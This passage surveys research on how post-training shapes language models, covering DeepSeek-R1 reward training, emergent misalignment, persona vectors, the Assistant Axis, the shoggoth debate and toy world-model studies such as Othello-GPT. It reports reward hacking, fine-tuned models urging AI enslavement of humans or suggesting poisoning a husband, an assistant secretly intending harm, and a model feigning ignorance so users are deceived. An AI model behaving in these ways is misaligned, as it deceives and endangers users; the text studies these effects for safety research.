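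A chat model trained this way is therefore still a next-token predictor in the sense that it assigns a probability to every possible next token and uses those probabilities to write. But the probabilities now only determine what the model itself will write, which makes them a rule for choosing actions rather than a forecast of existing text. As Lin notes, when the model's output can trigger searches or run programs, the same probabilities can control a whole sequence of actions.

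Models trained with rewards still do some forecasting. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model continued with the closing lines of a computer file in which such a sentence might appear, much as a base model would. But the training changes the predictor itself, rather than just filtering its output. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose official app runs a separate program that interrupts replies about sensitive Chinese politics. A downloaded copy of the model runs without that program but still tends to refuse, because training changed its parameters to produce refusals. Other groups have largely removed these refusals with more training.

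The New Atlantis argued in 2024 that ChatGPT, which made "glorified autocomplete" a common phrase, was the first language model to depart from purely predicting internet text. The magazine said that training with human feedback usually changed the parameters only slightly, but it expected the departure to grow as developers used more reinforcement learning.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

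A model can learn to write replies that a reward model scores highly but that aren't good, which is called reward hacking. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid much of this by using an ordinary program to compare the final answer with the known one or to run the code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

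DeepSeek's main experiment produced a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the imitation stage. A short instruction told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning or supplied examples of it.

For each question, the program drew 16 replies and scored each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 replies are correct and all have the right format, each correct reply scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct replies and lowers that of the tokens in the others. If all 16 replies are wrong, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from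 the question.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 replies per question, for a total of about 5.3 million replies. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human contestant. Using the most common answer among several replies raised it to 86.7 percent. The replies grew much longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Partway through, it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step. Rewarding only correct answers can have this effect because any habit that leads to more of them becomes more likely, as in the example of the two openings.

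DeepSeek set β to just 0.001 and replaced the starting model in the penalty with the current model every 400 steps. Each replacement lets the model move further from the base model. In the misconception example, a second round starting from 0.14 and 0.86 would end at 0.003 and 0.997. The formula with a fixed base model is therefore only a rough guide to R1-Zero, which could move much further from its base than a penalty like InstructGPT's would allow.

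R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The company trained the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating between imitation and rewards. The table shows scores after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison. The instruction test checks whether a reply meets explicit requirements, and the preference test measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model.

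| Model or stage | Mathematics contest | Following instructions | Preference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, rewards only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Rewards, mainly for reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Imitation of selected replies on many subjects | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Rewards for reasoning and for human preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

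Imitation greatly improved instruction-following but left the model 19 points behind R1-Zero in mathematics, a gap DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Rewards for correct answers closed most of that gap. The learned reward for preferences had its largest effect at the end, and DeepSeek used it only for the last 400 steps because longer training with it led to reward hacking. DeepSeek considers this method an open problem for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result.

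R1-Zero's reasoning built on its base model, which DeepSeek says already had the potential to reason. The base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code. It also contained some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include these pages on purpose.

### Adding ability or bringing it out

Text prediction still sets the limit of what chat models can achieve if rewards only bring out what a base model could already do, but not if rewards add ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested which is true by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that is right 1 percent of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 256.

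They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training with checkable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems that one 7-billion-parameter model solved as training progressed.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
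|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps helped about as much on new problems as on the training problems. After that, most of the gain came on the training problems, while the number of problems the model could solve at all kept falling. On the 30 problems of the mathematics contest, the base version solved 23 given enough attempts, and a tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a tuned model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that rewards make a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but don't give it new ones.

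With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in this contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of success within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest contest problems that the models had solved. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for five of six problems with the base model and for four of six with the tuned model. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because code has to pass a set of tests. The finding therefore seems to hold for these models, though the contest check covered very few problems.

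It is less clear how far the finding extends. The run in the table trained a fairly small model on about 460,000 replies, while R1-Zero's training used a far larger model and more than ten times as many replies. Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training would eventually overtake the base model. They also found that drawing more replies per question during training slightly improved results on the many-attempts measure. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes their conclusion, arguing that reward training can extend reasoning beyond the base model when it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks.

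A curriculum could matter because training compares replies within a group. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 replies contains a correct one only 1.6 percent of the time, so the model rarely learns anything from that problem. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 5 percent, 56 percent of the groups contain a correct reply. Each stage of training could then enable the model to solve some of the next stage's problems, even if the base model would practically never have solved the last ones. In the experiment on strings of binary digits, rewards helped when worked examples were rare but not absent in the training text, so the result is consistent with both sides of this dispute.

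Yue and colleagues also found that imitation could add ability where training with rewards had not. A small model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base version, however many attempts the two were given. This kind of training still consists of predicting the next token of existing text, although here the text came from a more capable model that had itself learned from rewards.

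Other research is mixed on whether post-training in general brings out existing abilities or teaches new ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. This is strong evidence that training brings out existing abilities, because a hundred parameters hold at most a few hundred bytes, too little to store much of a new skill. Anthropic cites Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn ciphers that are uncommon in their original training text. But it also cites Donoway and colleagues (2025), who trained small models on difficult chess puzzles and found that they seemed to acquire the ability from scratch.

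*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) supports the chess result. Its models did better when training could change all their parameters freely than when training was restricted to certain kinds of change, and it concludes that they were gaining new knowledge of chess rather than adapting what they already had. But the models learned from worked solutions as well as rewards, so the result shows that post-training can add ability, but not that rewards alone can. Anthropic calls the whole question "very poorly understood" and expects that much larger amounts of post-training will probably teach more from scratch.

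Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a base model could in principle produce any solution, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would succeed after enough attempts. Their measure therefore has to assume a practical limit on attempts. The number of attempts a model needs depends heavily on the length of the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all be right. A base model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts, while a tuned model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete it in 36 percent of attempts. Training may only have made each step more reliable, but the tuned model can now do a task that the base model would almost never finish.

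## Experiments on the assistant's character

If post-training mostly selects a character that the model learned from text, then teaching the Assistant one bad habit should also bring out other traits of speakers who have that habit. Researchers found some of the best evidence for this by accident.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI trained GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that would leave a program open to hackers. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but also said in unrelated conversations that AIs should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. The researchers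 named this emergent misalignment.

The tuned model gave such answers 20 percent of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a set of 48, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards, because the answers were interesting, but had fixed the 48 in advance. The 5.9 percent figure is therefore the fairer measure.

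Anthropic explains the result by asking what sort of person would answer an innocent request with vulnerable code. Suppose a competent, well-meaning programmer writes such code in 1 percent of replies and a malicious one in 50 percent. Each training example then multiplies the odds on the malicious character by 50. Even if those odds start at a million to one against, four examples make the malicious character more likely than the well-meaning one. Real training moves the parameters far less per example, but in the same direction. A careless programmer would also fit the examples but would not want to enslave people, which may be one reason most of the tuned model's answers stayed harmless.

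If the user asks for insecure code, both programmers would supply it, so the reply is no evidence about which of them is writing. Anthropic reports that training a model on the same code with such requests added does not make it broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't be the cause of the misalignment. Developers can add these requests to training data as a precaution, a method called inoculation prompting. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which it cut the misalignment rate of GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 to 3 percent, although suitable prompts could still bring back much of the bad behavior.

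*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The researchers also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, which carries very little information about how a villain talks, so the model must already have had most of that information. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona". It took only about 200 harmless examples to fully restore a model that had learned to write insecure code.

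Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. One feature, which they labeled "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed them. It is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the bad training seems to have strengthened a feature the model already had.

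Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace persona features to their origin. Four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. In a version of the largest model trained on only good advice, strengthening one feature raised the rate to 62 percent. They searched a million web pages for the text that most activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

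However, training models on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned, while training on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. The persona account can explain this difference, because a villainous reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant's character, whereas a story about a villain shows only that villains exist. Vetter and colleagues can't rule out that the wording of machine-written text causes the misalignment instead, since every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment was machine-written.

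The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The smaller models that Vetter and colleagues used learned from bad advice, which seems to have a stronger effect than bad code. Misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, with no significant change in its answers to other questions. A model can evidently learn to write bad code before its character changes, and the persona account doesn't explain that order.

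### Directions for traits and for the Assistant

The toxic persona feature came out of a search through millions of candidates. Researchers can also start from a trait and look for the matching pattern of activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes a method by Chen and colleagues, who tried it on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Given a trait such as "evil" and a description of it, a program writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The researchers record the model's activity while it replies and calculate

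persona vector = average activity in replies with the trait − average activity in replies without it

Whatever the two groups of replies have in common cancels out. The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activity as it writes. Adding the vector for evil produced talk of unethical acts, the one for sycophancy produced flattery, and the one for hallucination produced invented facts. The vectors also help predict the model's replies, because the one for evil becomes active before an evil reply begins.

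Chen and colleagues found that even training on wrong answers to math problems could make a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. Subtracting the vectors for these traits after training reversed this but made the model less capable. Adding them during training worked better. Some of what a model normally learns from bad examples is a general change of character, but with the vector for evil already supplied, the model could fit the examples without changing its own parameters in that direction. When the researchers then removed the vector, the model behaved much as it had before training.

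Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the idea to whole characters. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 replies. The researchers discarded replies that were out of character and averaged the model's activity over the rest to get a vector for each role. The direction along which these vectors differed most was very similar in all three models. It had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. The Assistant, recorded with no role assigned, was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity of the default Assistant minus the average over all the roles.

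Moving a model along this axis changes how it describes itself. When Qwen 3 was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. When steered away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. With even stronger steering in the same direction, the other two models produced mystical, theatrical prose. Without steering, prompts that assign a sinister role got harmful replies from the three models 65 to 89 percent of the time. Steering toward the Assistant made these prompts succeed less often on all three.

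Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. The models stayed near the Assistant's end when they helped with code, but drifted away when simulated users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In two of the models, Lu and colleagues kept activity along the axis from falling below the Assistant's typical level. This cut harmful replies to the prompts that assigned sinister roles by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

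To test whether the axis exists before post-training, the researchers took it from two tuned models and added it to the corresponding base models, which then completed phrases such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the base models wrote more about being therapists and consultants and less about having a spiritual purpose. In Gemma 2, the main directions along which roles differed were also nearly identical before and after post-training. For that comparison, however, the base model was only given replies that the tuned model had written. It evidently distinguishes the same characters, but it might not play them in the same way.

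### Changing what the model reads

Steering can show that a pattern of activity controls a character, but to test how the model acquired the pattern, researchers have to change the training text. In one small experiment that Anthropic describes, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training text described this behavior without giving any examples of it.

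*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a much larger experiment of this kind. The team drew up a list of values and had a language model write short first-person comments that applied them. They inserted the comments into about 10 percent of the training documents, each after a marker for the assistant. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One version was trained with the comments throughout, another with the same comments only near the end, and a third without them. All of them were finally trained on the same 300,000 sample conversations, written in the same character.

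The team tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The version trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the version trained on them late, and 18 points less often than the version trained without them. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a fifth of the text, the differences were only about 4 and 2 points.

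This benefit depended on what the team calls persona binding: the sample conversations had to match the character in the comments. In another test, the team removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the list. A model trained on the comments from the start still cited the missing articles, at 21 percent of its usual rate on average, while an ordinary model never did. Post-training had attached a character to the Assistant, and with it behavior that the post-training conversations didn't contain. This is close to a direct demonstration of persona selection, though in small models.

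The team goes further and concludes that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". The experiment doesn't establish that, because its post-training used only imitation, with no rewards. The new character was partly fragile. After further training on chemistry lessons, every version's rate of giving in to one set of harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. However, the versions with early comments kept their lead on the dilemmas.

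If a tuned model's character comes from its base model, the base model should also be able to recognize it. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a related idea with a tuned model of 7 billion parameters. A hidden instruction told the model that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but that it had no opportunity and should act helpfully. The model then gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a cashier's mistake, and Amram filtered out any replies that looked suspicious. The base model scored the rest by

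score = log P(reply | description of a secretly harmful assistant) − log P(reply | neutral description)

Amram added up the scores of 30 replies. When the base model scored one batch from the model with the hidden instruction and one from the model without it, it gave the right batch the higher total 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even a base model from a different developer reached 82 percent. When asked directly which instruction had produced the replies, the tuned model did worse than chance, at 36 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 48 percent.

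The base and tuned models therefore associate a description of a speaker with some of the same subtle habits of wording. Amram had to exclude a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant from one comparison because the base model rated it the best fit for any tuned model's replies. But the hidden intention came from an instruction rather than training, so the test shows how the two models interpret a description, not how the Assistant got its character. Part of the signal was also less specific than it looks, since a description that mentioned only an unspecified hidden intention worked just as well and also picked out replies from a model instructed to love owls.

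### Traits in other speakers

If post-training changed only the Assistant, the model should predict everyone else as well as before. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that told the Assistant to calculate a probability with dice if a coin came up heads, and to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message ended at the words "it came up". Claude continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. In 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, Claude consistently favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50 percent. Claude's prediction is worse than the base model's, because the user is not the Assistant and the Assistant's preferences don't affect how a fair coin lands.

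A much larger comparison also found that language models predict people less well after post-training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. In three families of open models, the base version predicted responses better than the post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but the gap grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period.

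Binz and colleagues checked whether models' top choices were still as accurate after post-training, and found that overconfidence in the most common response can't fully explain why post-trained models do worse at predicting people. The losses were largest in experiments on reasoning and language, where training for correct answers may remove the human errors a good predictor needs to reproduce. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details made almost no difference. Further training can also improve predictions. A model called Centaur, trained on many of these experiments, became better at predicting people in new ones.

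Both results show that the Assistant's traits, or at least the effects of training it, spread to text by other speakers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, looked for the same spread in fiction. They took 40 recent stories and scripts, stopped each one somewhat past the middle, and gave the characters' personalities, memories and goals to a language model, which played the rest without a plot to follow. Six models from different companies each played all 40. At each consequential choice, the researchers also recorded what the model did with the character's personality and goals removed but the name, location and factual memories kept. A judge model rated each action on a scale from giving way to crossing a line by force, theft or deception.

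The human authors had resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories. When six models replayed the stories, only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, and most came to a standstill. In one script, a secretary gets an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but neither accepts nor refuses it in any of the six models' replays. The models still retained the characters' details, since the characters scored between 87 and 96 out of 100 on average in interviews about their knowledge, relationships and values.

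In about three quarters of the choices, the model without a personality already did something that would have suited the character. A model can therefore score high for staying in character just by doing what it would have done anyway. When the personality called for a different choice, five models followed it 54 to 68 percent of the time, and Gemini did so 36 percent of the time. When a personality called for crossing a line, the character did something milder in 20 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. This caution might come from post-training, but they can't show that it does because they tested no base models.

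Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a possible mechanism in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They compared the features active when the model spoke as the Assistant, when it played an assigned role such as a janitor or a dog, and when it wrote a story with characters. The assigned roles kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added their own, while story characters lacked that core. Strengthening certain early features while the model was playing a role made it step out of the role and comment on how it would play the part. In this model, at least, the Assistant seems to perform assigned roles rather than being replaced by separate characters.

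### The shoggoth and the operating system

These findings bear on whether the Assistant is the only thing in a chat model that has aims. A popular drawing illustrates the view that the network plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. It shows a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the network might stop playing the Assistant in an unusual situation.

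In the operating system view, the network only runs the characters, as a computer's operating system runs other programs without sharing their purposes. If this view is right, developers can make a chat model's goals safe by giving the Assistant a good character. If the network is instead a shoggoth with goals of its own, even a perfect Assistant would not guarantee that the model's goals are safe.

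Anthropic also describes possibilities in between. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies. Or it might usually play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, so neither character lies, but the user is still deceived. The switching mechanism serves a purpose that neither character has, though it is far too simple to count as a monster with plans. Another possibility is an actor, a humanlike character who plays the Assistant, perhaps unfaithfully.

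Emergent misalignment and the steering experiments are good evidence that a model's characters come from its training text, but they don't decide between these views, because a shoggoth could draw its masks from that text too. The evidence against a strong shoggoth is that tuned models usually show no goals of their own outside a chat. They mostly write what a base model would, as when Claude continued the request for a cat poem as a computer file.

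The coin-flip test rules out the strictest operating system view, in which a tuned model is still a neutral predictor of everyone, and the results on human participants are also evidence against it. Anthropic suggests three explanations for the coin result. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as a shoggoth might. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into other speakers, which a looser operating system view allows. Or the model may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. One could try to distinguish these explanations by having the coin decide which task an unrelated system gets. If the network had acquired a preference for avoiding the unpleasant task itself, that preference would not favor either side of the coin, but leaked traits might still bias the result.

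Either leakage or an actor would also explain the cautious characters in the story replays. The features that Danilov and colleagues found fit the actor explanation slightly better, since the assigned roles contained the Assistant and the story characters did not. Amram's result shows that a network can hold information that the Assistant fails to report when asked, but it doesn't show that the network has aims.

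A weakness of the persona account is that it can explain away a lot of apparent counterevidence. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized and called it true. Few human characters would do this. Anthropic's best guess is that the model was trying to play a consistent Assistant and failed, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if every inhuman reply is treated as a failed attempt to play the Assistant, no such reply can count against the account. Its predictions about training are easier to test, and the control with requested code could have contradicted them.

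Anthropic has two general reasons to expect that the Assistant accounts for most of a chat model's goals. First, post-training may teach the model little that is new. In one study Anthropic cites, under 1 percent of the features in a tuned model were specific to that model. Second, reusing a character the model can already play is an easier way to get good scores than building a new source of goals. But rewards can also produce goal-directed behavior without any persona, since networks that start from random parameters have learned superhuman chess from rewards alone, with no human games to imitate. Longer training with rewards gives this more opportunity to happen. Anthropic did not find the persona account any less useful as post-training grew in 2025, but it considers the question open. The *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* team has not yet tested whether the character it introduced would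 survive training with rewards.

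## Small models trained on worlds the experimenters control

It is hard to check whether a chat model has a world model, because nobody has a complete description of the world its training text came from. Researchers therefore train small models on systems with known rules, such as a board game or a planet in orbit. They write out a large number of sequences from the system as tokens and train a model from random parameters to predict the next token. They never give the model the rules or the state of the system, so if its internal activity tracks that state, it must have learned to do so from prediction.

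Researchers usually find out with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to predict some fact from a network's internal activity, such as whether a square on the board is empty. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activity contains that information. But the probe may have learned to compute the fact itself, so researchers also train one on the activity of an untrained network for comparison. A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information, so researchers follow it with an intervention, in which they change the activity to represent a different fact and check whether the output changes to match.

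### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know the current color of each disc, which a list of past moves doesn't give directly.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT model on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each token named the square of one move, so the vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four filled at the start. On new games, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one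 of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top choice was illegal 0.02 percent of the time on test games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, misclassified at least 20 percent of squares. A probe with one extra layer misclassified 1.7 percent, compared with 26 percent when applied to an untrained network.

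For the intervention, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the model's activity in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the old board. Then they compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The model can't have memorized moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from a representation of the board.

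That representation was simpler than it first seemed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were right for up to 99.6 percent of squares, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75 percent. The two colors swap roles after every move, so a linear probe for color would have to reverse its output each turn. Using the player-based classification, a researcher could change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a single vector to the activity in each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

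In the second half of the game, the model often computed all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so the board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also learned a shortcut for late positions, where few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Altering the model's internal board still changed its late moves to match, so it seems to use both methods.

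The basic finding has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, on the game. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy, using a method that needs no labeled examples. They also found that the models had learned similar features.

### Addition on a circle

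Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the whole calculation that an even smaller network performs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

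The network converts each number into a rotation. At one of the frequencies it uses, adding 1 corresponds to 14/113 of a full turn. Leaving out whole turns, 100 becomes 44/113 of a turn and 50 becomes 22/113. Together they make 66/113, which is also the rotation for 37. The network combines the rotations using the standard trigonometric formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives each candidate answer c a score close to

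score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine has its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the correct one.

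To confirm this account, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but improved when they removed everything else, with its loss falling by 70 percent.

In its first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorized them like a lookup table and did badly on new ones. Over the next 8,000 passes, the rotation method formed inside the network while its loss on both the training pairs and new ones stayed nearly flat. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose to almost 100 percent as the memorized answers faded. The network needed weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, or some similar constraint to switch methods. Because it already fitted the training pairs before the switch, its training loss barely changed.

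*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes later work which found that some networks solve the problem by a second method, nicknamed "Pizza" to go with the original "Clock". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can change which method a network learns, but proposes a single abstract algorithm behind them all. Multiplication was harder to interpret, because networks in an earlier study used every frequency with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* analyzes such a network in terms of discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. As with the colors in Othello, a representation can seem to have no pattern until researchers find the right way to describe it.

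### Beliefs about a hidden state

Othello players can see the whole board, but readers of ordinary text have to infer much of what is going on. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied this with sequences from systems whose state is hidden. One of its examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random digit. An observer who knows the pattern but joins partway through has to work out where they are in it.

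An observer who has seen only "01" can tell that these are the two fixed digits, so the next digit is random. If the observer has seen only "10", either the 0 was random and the next digit is 0, or the 1 was random and the next digit is 1. These cases are equally likely, so the observer should give 0 and 1 equal chances after either opening. But the digit after next is certain to be 0 only if the opening was "01". An ideal observer therefore has to distinguish the two openings, even though they lead to the same prediction for the next token.

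The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. With three states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one process with three states, the beliefs of an ideal observer form a fractal in this triangle. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from this process and fitted a linear map from its 64-number vectors to the correct beliefs. The map's outputs formed the same fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on a fifth of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted the map, every output landed in the middle of the triangle, so the map alone can't have created the pattern.

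The experimenters used a second process to test whether the network represents beliefs differently even when they give the same next-token prediction. This process produces two random digits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variation a fit explains). They matched differences in next-token predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. Training to predict one token at a time had therefore produced representations with information about tokens beyond the next one.

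Shai and colleagues found these representations with the equivalent of a probe and did not test whether the network updates its beliefs as an ideal observer would. Their processes had only three to five hidden states. They expect that a model of real language would have to compress its beliefs, because there would be far more states than its vectors have entries. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests that a model could save space by representing separate parts of a system separately. Ten independent parts with three states each have 59,049 combinations, but 30 probabilities are enough to describe beliefs about them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead changes the training, so that a transformer predicts its own next internal state as well as the next token.

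### Directions without a map

A model can make nearly perfect predictions without keeping track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues use this example to argue for stricter tests, which they applied to models trained on taxi routes.

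Researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a sequence containing the start, the destination and a compass direction for every step. One model learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100 percent of the time. The model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

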